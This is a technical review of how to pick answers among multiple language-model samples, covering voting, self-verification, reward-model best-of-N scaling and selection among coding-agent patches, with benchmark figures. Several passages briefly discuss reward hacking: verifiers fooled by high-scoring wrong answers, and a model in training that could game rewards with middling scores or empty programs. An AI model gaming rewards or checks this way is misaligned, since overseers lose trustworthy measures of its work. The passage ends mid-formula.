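An equally weighted vote among models of unequal quality can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some overlap is inevitable with only three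 wrong options, and the vote also gave models with under 60% accuracy the same weight as the best one.

Mixing samples from different models works better when the models are similarly accurate but fail on different questions. Chen found that samples from such a group beat repeated samples from one equally good model.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups produced fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine, but the gains were small. On MMLU-Pro, the diverse groups answered 83.9% of questions correctly and the others 83.1%. On HLE, a very hard benchmark, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because their votes more often produced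 no answer.

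## Must the checker be stronger than the solver?

A model that misreads a problem while solving it may misread it the same way while checking the solution. This is the main reason to doubt that a model can choose well among its own samples, and to use a stronger checker. Several working systems nevertheless use one model for both jobs. The amount of evidence a checker needs depends on the vote it has to overrule, which explains much of this apparent conflict.

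### When a verdict should overturn a vote

A vote count is already evidence about which answer is right. Agrawal and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence on GSM8K, with four samples per problem. Answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three votes 77.8%. The corresponding odds (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) are about 0.107, 1.04 and 3.5.

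When a checker accepts an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the answer's odds by the checker's likelihood ratio, which is its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. Suppose three samples give one answer, a fourth gives another, and the checker accepts the fourth. Its odds rise from 0.107 to 0.107 times the likelihood ratio, and they have to pass 3.5 before the system should switch. In general, the system should overturn the vote only if

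TPR ÷ FPR > (odds of the majority answer) ÷ (odds of the challenger).

A 3–1 split therefore needs a likelihood ratio above about 32, and a 2–1–1 split needs one above 9.7. A tie needs only a ratio above 1, so any checker better than chance can help break it.

The rule is stricter than necessary. At most one of two different answers is right, so the checker's acceptance of the challenger is also evidence against the majority answer, and the comparison of odds leaves this out. If the checker is equally likely to accept a wrong challenger whichever other answer is right, the system should compare 9.7% × TPR with 77.8% × FPR for a 3–1 split. The threshold for TPR/FPR is then about 8, and for a 2–1–1 split it is about 5.

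### One prompt, two checkers

Agrawal and colleagues then ran their clean-verdict rule with two checkers, keeping the candidates and the prompt the same. One checker was the solver itself, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open reasoning model from OpenAI. The solvers were three small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. All three answered the GSM8K problems, and two of them also answered MATH and JEEBench.

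| Selector | GSM8K | MATH | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 89.3% | 56.8% | 22.0% |
| Solver checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, same prompt | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form judging | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The larger checker beat voting on all three benchmarks. When the solver checked itself, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, although the last drop could be due to chance. Universal Self-Consistency, which also relies on the solver's own judgement, made no significant difference on any of them.

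The likelihood ratios explain the difference. On GSM8K, the solvers accepted 57.0% of their correct answers and 36.5% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. Their ratio was 1.3 on MATH and 1.1 on JEEBench, far too low to overturn anything but a tie. The ratios for gpt-oss-120b were 47.5, 11.8 and 48.9, respectively. Most of its corrections came on 2–1–1 splits, ties and four-way disagreements, where the threshold is low. On MATH it also overturned five 3–1 majorities, which the odds rule did not justify at a ratio of 11.8. All five changes were right, which fits the lower threshold better, although five cases are few.

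Solvers checking their own work often discussed a condition and still approved a solution that misused it. Agrawal and colleagues examined 41 self-checks on problems that they had altered by changing one condition, and 83% of the checks made this error with the changed condition. In one problem, Sara earns $4 for each mowing after the first four. The checker copied that condition word for word and then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

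The gain did not come from the detailed prompt, which required the checker to quote facts and test conditions. A free-form judge, using the same model and candidates, reasoned without a required format and then named an answer or none. It beat the detailed prompt by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points and used less compute. When it named an answer on JEEBench, it was right 98.1% of the time.

Half of the test problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to vet, which could have favoured it. On the original problems, its gains with the detailed prompt were still 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. gpt-oss-120b differs from the solvers in model family, size and reasoning training, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

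Agrawal and colleagues also left out two controls. The first is a vote among eight samples, which would use about as much compute as the checker. The fourth sample had added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points to the vote, so four more would probably not add five points. The second, more important control is how well gpt-oss-120b does when it simply answers the problems.

### Do larger models check themselves better?

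The solvers in that experiment were weak, but larger models have the same problem. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B scored 12 of its own candidates per problem on seven benchmarks. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate did worse than voting on five of them, including GPQA (26.3% against 33.3%), and came within 0.1 points of voting on the other two.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many pairs of solver and verifier, drawn from 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They use a measure called verifier gain:

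verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (solver's accuracy).

A verifier's gain is more informative than its accuracy. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Verifier gain can still overstate what resampling achieves. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 90% are correct, so verifier gain is 40 points. But resampling until the verifier accepts an answer still solves only half the problems, because the model never writes a correct answer to the others. Verifier gain did track which pairs improved most in tests of 144 pairs with up to ten attempts per problem, so it is better suited to ranking pairs than to predicting how much they will improve.

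Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when the solver came from another family. Stronger solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a related model had written. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do much of their checking while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

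Some of the advantage of checking another family's answers may come from the solvers' strength. A strong model that checks itself has few errors to remove, while models in other families are weaker on average and make errors that are easier to spot. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This is a separate sign of bias, but similarity and strength may be related.

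Verification helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where checking can take less work than solving. It helped less on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't check a proposed answer either.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well stronger models check the individual steps of solutions to open-ended mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions and one another's. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own work. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, called nearly everything correct, and its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch.

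But a stronger checker doesn't always help much. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a checker rose steadily with its accuracy as a solver on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. As checkers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were about equally useful on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong solvers. This was only because neither added more than about ten points in those cases.

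They attribute this to checkers often solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. On hard problems, checkers made a mistake in their own solution in 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer.

### Is the checker selecting or solving?

If a checker works out its own answer, a system that seems to select well may only be running a better solver. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests this on questions about long videos by running the verifier twice on each question, once with the candidates and once without:

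selection increment = (accuracy when choosing among candidates) − (accuracy when answering alone).

Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each of 1,837 multiple-choice questions in Video-Holmes, which tests reasoning about what happens in a video. The vote scored 58.9%, and coverage was 78.8%.

| Verifier | Answering alone | Selection increment, points | Compared with the vote, points |
|---|---|---|---|
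| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | +17.6 | below |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | +10.9 | below |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

A high selection increment does not mean that a verifier is a good selector. Seeing the candidates helped the weakest verifier most, because it did so badly without them, but it still did much worse than counting votes. Only the two strongest verifiers did better than counting votes, and they gained least from seeing the candidates.

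Qwen3.5-27B also served as its own verifier and matched the vote almost exactly. Its increment of 28.7 points is hard to interpret because it depends on how the test obtains the verifier's own answer. The model scored only 27.7% when it answered alone as the verifier, compared with 55.6% for its single answers as the generator.

On TempCompass, a benchmark about the order and timing of events, Muse Spark 1.1 chose the right answer 87.2% of the time, eight points better than the vote. It scored about one point higher when it answered alone, so selection added compute without improving accuracy. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, selecting with either Muse Spark 1.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol lowered accuracy.

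A verifier can also get credit for selection when it has solved the problem itself, because most studies count a correct answer as a successful selection even if it was not among the candidates. When *Selecting or Solving?* gave credit only for answers from the pool, the best margin on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Liu's experiment shows how much a weak pool of candidates can limit a strong checker. Four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved every problem once, and their most common answer was used to pick among Qwen's 12 candidates. On AIME 2024 this reached 56.7%, the best a perfect selector could do with that pool. The panel's most common answer, used directly, was right 70.0% of the time. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gap is four problems. On the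 other six benchmarks, the two methods scored within about three points of each other.

The same probably applies to Agrawal and colleagues' MATH result. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, selection could not exceed the small solvers' coverage of 68.8%. In Komiyama and colleagues' experiment, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved about 76% of AIME 2025 problems with a single answer, and AIME is harder than MATH. So gpt-oss-120b would very likely have done better by answering the MATH problems itself. Selection would still save calls to the large model when the samples agree, as they did on 38% of MATH problems and 74% of GSM8K problems.

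A developer with a small labelled set can compare the vote, the verifier choosing among candidates, and the verifier answering alone. The last needs only one extra call per question.

### When a model can choose among its own samples

The strongest evidence for self-checking comes from Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, who had models compare their own solutions in pairs. Their method has four steps:

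1. Draw up to 16 solutions to a problem.
2. Show the model two of them at a time and have it rate both from 1 to 10. A large difference in ratings counts for more than a small one.
3. Make sure that every solution takes part in a minimum number of comparisons.
4. Spend the remaining comparisons on solutions with similar running scores, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, and submit the one with the highest score.

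Choosing among 16 candidates took at most 48 pairwise comparisons, rather than the 120 needed to compare every pair. On CodeContests, GPT-OSS-20B reached 73.3% with these comparisons and 66.1% when it rated each solution separately. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight code changes per issue and then judged them from the issue and the changes alone. The first change resolved 26.3% of the issues, the one with the best separate rating 28.3%, and the winner of the pairwise comparisons 33.3%.

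Separate ratings often failed because the model gave nearly everything full marks. On one problem, 12 of 16 programs scored 10 out of 10, and the system submitted one that was too slow, while the side-by-side comparison favoured a faster algorithm. In Landesberg's small tournaments, however, pairwise judging had no advantage over separate scores, so the benefit probably depends on the task and the judge.

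The likelihood-ratio rule explains why a weak self-checker can help here but do harm in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment. Two code changes rarely have the same text, so each candidate has one vote and the threshold is 1. If a model is right 30% of the time and accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as the small solvers did on GSM8K, an answer it accepts is right 40% of the time. That is better than a single sample, but it doesn't justify overruling a majority that is right 78% of the time. Singh and colleagues mainly compared self-checking with single samples, separate ratings and a method that merges solutions, so they leave open whether it beats a vote on what the programs output.

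Repeating the check can also raise the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1.6 per check and independent verdicts, eight acceptances in a row would overturn a 3–1 split even under the stricter threshold. Repeated verdicts from one model are not fully independent, but repetition was enough for Gemini 1.5 Pro to beat the vote in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, checking Pro's solutions, also beat the vote on two of three benchmarks, so a checker does not have to be the better solver.

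Training can also improve self-checking. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write programs and to compare pairs of them in the same run. The model could collect partial reward by giving every program a middling score, so they rewarded only scores close to the truth. It could also learn to write empty programs that were easy to reject, so they trained only on pairs with at least one correct program. On three coding benchmarks, the trained model chose better among its own samples than one trained on separate ratings, by 6.5 to 7.3 points. Its single answers also improved by 2.7 to 8.7 points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

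*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that similar training made small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions. Korman also compared trained and untrained signals on problems with both right and wrong samples. Choosing by the solver's own confidence, an untrained signal, scored 63.1% on GSM8K, well below the 75.4% from voting. On Countdown, it scored 75.7%, about the same as voting, while the trained inverse model scored 96.9%.

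## Does taking the highest score work as samples multiply?

An accept-or-reject verifier caps accuracy because the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, including wrong ones. Top-score selection submits only the highest-scoring candidate, and Dorner et al. note that Anthropic used it for the "high compute" mode of Claude 4. Drawing more samples keeps raising the top score, but this can lift accuracy past the cap only if the highest-scoring candidates are mostly correct.

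### The limit as N grows

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p. Let g_c(y) be the density of correct candidates at score y, and g_w(y) the density of wrong ones. Among candidates that score y, the share that are correct is

share correct at y = p × g_c(y) ÷ (p × g_c(y) + (1 − p) × g_w(y)).

Iyengar proves that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the share of correct candidates at the upper end of the score scale. If scores come in steps, as with a judge that marks out of 100, the limit is the share of correct candidates among those with the highest mark that occurs. This limit can be higher or lower than the accept-or-reject ceiling, because that ceiling is an average over all accepted candidates, not just those with the top scores.

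Three cases with normally distributed scores show how much the limits can differ. In each, p is 0.3 and the scores of correct candidates have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

- Wrong candidates have a mean of 0 and the same spread. Each extra point of score then multiplies the odds of being correct by about 2.7. The share correct is 21% at a score of 0, 66% at 2 and 93% at 4, so accuracy tends to 100%.
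- Wrong candidates have exactly the same distribution as correct ones. The score carries no information, and accuracy stays at 30% for every N.
- Wrong candidates have a mean of 0 and a spread of 2. Correct candidates still score higher on average, but very high scores come almost entirely from wrong ones. The share correct peaks at about 50% near a score of 1.3, then falls to 26% at 3 and below 1% at 5, so accuracy tends to zero.

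The table gives the accuracy of top-score selection in each case.

| Samples | Coverage | Wrong: mean 0, spread 1 | Wrong: same as correct | Wrong: mean 0, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 30% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 52% | 30% | 37% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 70% | 30% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 84% | 30% | 4% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

In the last column, top-score selection would look worthwhile in a trial with two or four samples, but with 16 it does worse than not selecting.

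### Why spread beats the average

Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy with their verifier rose as they sampled more candidates, then fell beyond about 400. They attributed the drop to solutions that fooled the verifier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the general problem, in which responses selected for high scores from an imperfect reward model can score poorly on the quality that the model is supposed to measure.

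Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens. Among N samples, about pN are correct and (1 − p)N are wrong. Top-score selection succeeds if the best score in the first group beats the best score in the second. For normal scores with mean μ and spread σ, the highest of m draws is roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln m).

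A group's mean adds a fixed amount to its top score, but its spread is multiplied by a factor that keeps growing with m. The group with the larger spread therefore eventually has the higher top score, whatever the means. The means decide which group scores higher only if the spreads are equal.

A different rule applies to the first few samples. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. If scores are normally distributed, this happens when correct candidates have the higher mean score. As samples are added, accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, dip before it rises, or rise before it falls. Yano and colleagues call the last pattern reward hacking. It occurs when correct candidates have the higher mean score but wrong ones have the larger spread.

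They estimate the number of samples at which the wrong candidates catch up as

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This gives a rough scale and not the exact best N, but it is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and correct candidates have a spread of 1, a spread of 1.5 among the wrong ones gives a crossover at about 7 samples. A spread of 1.25 gives about 3,000, and a spread of 1.1 gives a number with 22 digits. A small excess of spread therefore does no harm at any N that anyone would use, while a large one does harm almost at once.

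Even when the highest score becomes more likely to belong to a correct candidate as N grows, the chance of failure falls slowly. With normally distributed scores, it shrinks only about as fast as a power of N, whereas with a perfect selector it shrinks exponentially. In the most favourable column of the table, the chance of failure is still 16% with 100 samples, although at least one of them is almost certainly correct.

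Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues released, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger spread, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as N grows. Accuracy did fall in some settings, and in others it levelled off or rose much more slowly than coverage.

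They also propose a rule for when to stop sampling, which needs no correct answers:

1. Fit two normal curves to the scores of the samples drawn so far.
2. Treat the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower curve has the larger spread, calculate n* from the two curves.
4. Stop once the number of samples has passed both n* and 32, and submit the highest-scoring candidate.

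They tested the rule with a reward model for which the rise-then-fall pattern was especially common. On problems with that pattern, the rule was more accurate than ordinary top-score selection and used far fewer samples. Stopping early can't help on problems where accuracy keeps rising. The second step is also a guess. If a reward model prefers the wrong answers to a problem, the rule swaps the two curves, and the mistake can't be detected from the scores.

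### Stopping at the first good score

Rejection sampling uses the same scores but sets a threshold in advance, draws samples one at a time and submits the first that reaches it. Dorner et al. prove that, under weak assumptions, it is more accurate than top-score selection for the same average number of samples. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows.

They derive the limit from the verifier's ROC curve of TPR against FPR. If s is the slope of the curve at its starting point, where the threshold is strictest, the limit is

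s × p ÷ (s × p + 1 − p).

The slope is the ratio of correct to wrong densities at the top of the scale, so this is another form of Iyengar's limit. With p = 0.3, the limit is 68% for a slope of 5 and 96% for a slope of 50. If some threshold accepts some correct candidates and no wrong ones, rejection sampling reaches 100% with a finite average number of draws.

Rejection sampling does better because it stops as soon as a sample scores high enough and keeps drawing until one does, while top-score selection always draws N. In the first of the three cases above, a threshold that takes 16 draws on average to meet gives 75% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best of 16. The advantage depends on high scores being a good sign that an answer is correct. In the third case, a threshold that takes 16 draws on average to meet gives only 15% accuracy, compared with 22% for the best of 16.

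Rejection sampling also has practical drawbacks. The threshold controls the number of draws only indirectly, and the samples are hard to generate in parallel, so users may wait longer.

The gain from the first few samples and the limit depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve, so small trials predict the limit poorly. Dorner et al. prove that, in rejection sampling, any accuracy results up to a given budget are consistent with one verifier whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and another whose accuracy rises to 100%. If the ROC curve has the usual shape, where stricter thresholds always give more reliable acceptances, accuracy can't fall, but it may still either stay where it is or rise to 100%.

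Top-score selection is correspondingly hard to forecast. Iyengar's formula was more accurate than a fitted power law for accept-or-reject verifiers, but less accurate for top-score selection among up to 16 code changes per issue on SWE-Bench Verified. There, its average error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the power law.

### Verifier-guided search falls behind plain sampling

Top-score selection can also steer generation while the model is still writing. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a version in which the model writes a solution one step at a time. After each step, a verifier scores all the partial solutions, and the system keeps the b best and continues each in eight ways. Yu and colleagues compared the resulting b complete solutions with b independent samples. They measured coverage, so the search did not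 have to choose a final answer.

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, with verifiers of the same size. One type of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. On GSM8K, search with the step-by-step verifier was more than 20 points ahead with one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, search with the other verifier fell behind at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

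The table shows how this depended on difficulty for DeepSeekMath with the verifier that predicts the final outcome. MATH grades its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. In the last row, the training data had no level 5 problems.

| Problems | Search minus sampling, 1 solution | Search minus sampling, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
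| Level 5 | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, unseen in training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Search fell furthest behind on the hardest and least familiar problems, where guidance would be most useful. The comparison favored search, because search generated eight continuations for every path it kept. Keeping b at 8 and giving the verifier more partial solutions to choose from did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

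In 77–89% of the unsolved problems, the model had written a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked all such solutions too low to keep. Independent sampling avoids this because it never discards unfinished solutions. Choosing partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, improved the selection step by 1.6 to 11.8 points over always keeping the top scorers. A larger verifier or more training data might also have narrowed the gap, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

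### The judge's approval rises faster than accuracy

A developer with no correct answers to check against might use the judge's verdicts to tell whether sampling is working. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how misleading this can be. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, then accepted or rejected each program without running it. For each problem, the system submitted a random accepted program. Hidden tests showed which programs worked.

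| Programs per problem | Judge accepts the submission | Submission passes the hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 47% | 27% | 20 points |
| 16 | about 88% | 29% | 58.8 points |

This is the simplest form of top-score selection, because the judge has only two possible verdicts and every accepted program ties for the top score. With 16 programs, the judge almost always finds one to accept, so approval rises towards 100% while accuracy stays at the ceiling set by the judge's precision. The gap can therefore widen without the judge getting worse, and any fallible judge would show some version of this. The experiment shows that a judge's approval rate is useless for measuring progress when the same judge chose the answers.

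A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap at 16 programs to 37.8 points. Requiring it to write its own solution before assessing a program reduced the gap further, to 22.7 points. The same instruction made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, with a gap of 63.7 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A judge can also narrow the gap by rejecting more programs, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

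### One set of scores, two benchmarks

A scoring method that selects well on one task may not do so on another. Iyengar tested top-score selection using Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On 500 MATH problems, with 4 to 64 samples, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single verdict by one judge.

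The GPQA result is hard to reconcile with the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported for Weaver on the same benchmark. Saad-Falcon's team used answers from Llama 3.3 70B, while Iyengar used answers from Llama 3.1 70B to 646 questions. The change of model version seems unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. Until someone explains it, Weaver's performance on hard science questions remains unsettled.

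### Letting many small contests vote

The remedies for misleading top scores limit the influence of any one unusually high score. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) notes that top-score selection is partly random, because a fresh set of N samples may produce a different winner. On one MMLU-Pro problem, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30% of the time, and top-score selection was right less than 80% of the time even with very many samples. But if the correct answer is the most frequent winner, repeating the selection many times and voting among the winners would choose it almost every time.

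Repeating the contest with new samples would use too much compute, so their method reuses the samples it already has:

1. Draw N samples and score each one.
2. Form about 10,000 small pools by picking m of the N samples at random, with repeats allowed.
3. Record the answer of the highest-scoring sample in each pool.
4. Submit the answer that wins the most pools.

The pool size m must be much smaller than N. If m equalled N, the top-scoring sample would appear in 63% of the pools and win every one of them, so the vote would always return the top-score answer. Rakhsha and colleagues set m either to the square root of N or to a value the system chooses by checking how stable the results are, and both choices performed about equally well. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top-scoring sample wins only about 8% of the pools, and the top eight samples together win about half. The result is a vote weighted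 by each sample's rank, which falls between majority voting and top-score selection.

With 128 samples per problem, the method beat top-score selection in 25 of the 30 combinations of three small generators, two reward models and five benchmarks. The table shows the results for the generator Qwen2.5-3B with the reward model GRM.

| Benchmark | Top score | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
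|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of weighted voting fell sharply, possibly because the method depends on the size of the raw scores. Majority of the Bests uses only the order of the scores.

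Comparing Majority of the Bests with top-score selection overstates its gains, because top-score selection was a weak baseline. On MATH, it did worse than plain voting in five of the six combinations of generator and reward model. Majority of the Bests gained 0 to 2.5 points over weighted voting on the same benchmark.

The method helps most when the correct answer wins most pools but not all. If a wrong answer wins most pools, the vote removes the chance that top-score selection would have been right by luck. Rakhsha and colleagues found that, with 64 samples, top-score selection succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175 of 500 MMLU-Pro mathematics problems, so the vote can noticeably help or hurt on roughly a third of them.

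### Ignoring rare answers

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, remove rare answers before looking at the scores:

1. Draw N samples and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α.
3. Submit the remaining answer with the highest score.

The threshold is needed because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare answers. Suppose its root-mean-square error over the generator's answers is ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with probability q has weight q in that average, so its own error can be as large as ε ÷ √q. With ε = 0.1, the score of an answer that turns up 25% of the time is off by at most 0.2, but the score of one that turns up 1% of the time can be off by 1, the full length of the scale.

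Drawing more samples brings in more rare answers, and top-score selection picks whichever of them the reward model overrates most. Di and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from top-score selection grows in proportion to ε × √N until accuracy is close to its lowest. First discarding answers below a suitable frequency threshold keeps the loss bounded however large N becomes, but that threshold is three-quarters of the correct answer's probability, which a deployed system doesn't know.

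The test of the method used 500 samples per MATH problem from Qwen3-4B, scored by a reward model trained for mathematics. Each answer's score was the average over all the samples that gave it.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest score, all answers | 83.6% |
| Highest score among answers that appear at least 2 times | 86.0% |
| At least 3 times | 86.8% |
| At least 8 times | 87.4% |
| Majority voting | 86.4% |

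Discarding answers that appeared only once gave most of the improvement over top-score selection. The gain over majority voting was at most one point (five problems), and only with the best threshold. On AIME 2024, top-score selection tended to get worse as N grew from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and was the most accurate of the three methods from 200 samples on.

Both remedies require final answers that a program can match, so neither applies directly to essays or reports. A frequency threshold also removes the main advantage of scoring over voting, which is that scoring can select a rare correct answer. In Zhao and colleagues' AIME example, requiring an answer to appear twice would have discarded the single correct sample that repeated checking identified.

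## Is accuracy lost in generating or in choosing?

A better selector can fix a failure only if the pool contained a correct candidate. If it didn't, the system needs more samples or a better generator. Galanti and colleagues found that the proportions of these two kinds of failure varied across sets of short programs.

Researchers can make the same count on more realistic work by using coding agents. An agent reads a bug report, explores the code, runs commands and submits a patch (a set of code changes). SWE-bench Verified has 500 such issues, with hidden tests that check whether each patch works. The selector never sees these tests, but researchers can run them on every candidate afterwards to find which failures had a correct patch in the pool.

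### A small model choosing among its own patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempt each issue eight times. Their selector then worked in three steps:

1. Show a judge the issue and one patch, and ask whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. Ask five times, and drop any patch that never gets a yes.
2. Have GPT-5.4 nano compare every pair of remaining patches, in both orders. A patch wins a pairing only if the model prefers it both times.
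3. Submit the patch with the most wins.

The judge ran no code. It read up to 2,000 characters of the issue and up to 8,000 of each patch. Before comparing two patches, it had to write a hypothesis about the bug and check each patch against that hypothesis.

One attempt solved 67.0% of the issues. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%, and the selector chose a correct patch on 76.4%. Of the 118 issues the system failed, 105 (89%) had no correct patch among the eight, and the selector missed a correct patch on only 13. Using 16 attempts raised the 79.0% to 79.2%, or one more issue. A perfect selector would have added 2.6 points, so any larger improvement would have required a different generator.

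The 67.0% baseline comes from a separate run of the agent. The eight attempts in the pool averaged 68.4%, and using that average as the baseline lowers oracle-gap recovery from the reported 78% to about 75%.

Selection cost little compared with generation. The eight attempts cost $0.90 per issue. Adding one comparison per pair, without the yes-or-no step, gave 75.5% accuracy at a total cost of $0.97, and three comparisons per pair gave 76.2% at $1.10. Judging used 2.8% of the tokens on SWE-bench Verified but 98% on the mathematics benchmarks, where answers are short and checking a solution repeatedly takes far more tokens than writing it.

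The selector worked less well on patches from other generators. With pairwise comparison alone, recovery was 46% for Qwen3.6-27B, 58% for Qwen3.6-35B and 27% for Google's Gemma-4-31B. On the Gemma patches, the selector scored 61.0%, while submitting the shortest patch scored 62.8%. But the shortest-patch rule isn't a safe substitute, because it scored 29.4% on the Qwen3.6-35B patches, compared with 53.8% for a random choice.

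### Systems that run tests on the patches

A selector can also run the patches on tests that the agents write. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each issue, the model wrote a test script that tried to reproduce the bug, then wrote a patch, and revised both after seeing the results. The system repeated this process ten times, then ran all ten scripts on all ten patches. Finally, the model wrote new tests to tell the three best patches apart, looked at the results and picked one.

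| Selector | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% |
| Model reads all ten patches | 52.0% |
| Most generated tests passed | 53.0% |
| Model reads the top three patches | 55.6% |
| Model writes new tests for the top three | 57.4% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 69.8% |

The full method recovered about half the gap between a random choice and a perfect selector. Having the model read all ten patches did slightly worse than counting passed tests, but having it read only the three that passed the most tests did better than either. The count was good enough to remove weak patches, and the model was better at close decisions. Selection accounted for under 6% of the benchmark's total cost of $2,292.

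Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, used the generated tests without any judge. Eight runs of Qwen3.5-27B each produced a patch and two sets of tests, one meant to expose the bug and one meant to guard behaviour that already worked. The system then ran every run's tests on every other run's patch. The score of patch i is

score(i) = (1/K) × Σ (0.3 × B_ij + 0.7 × R_ij),

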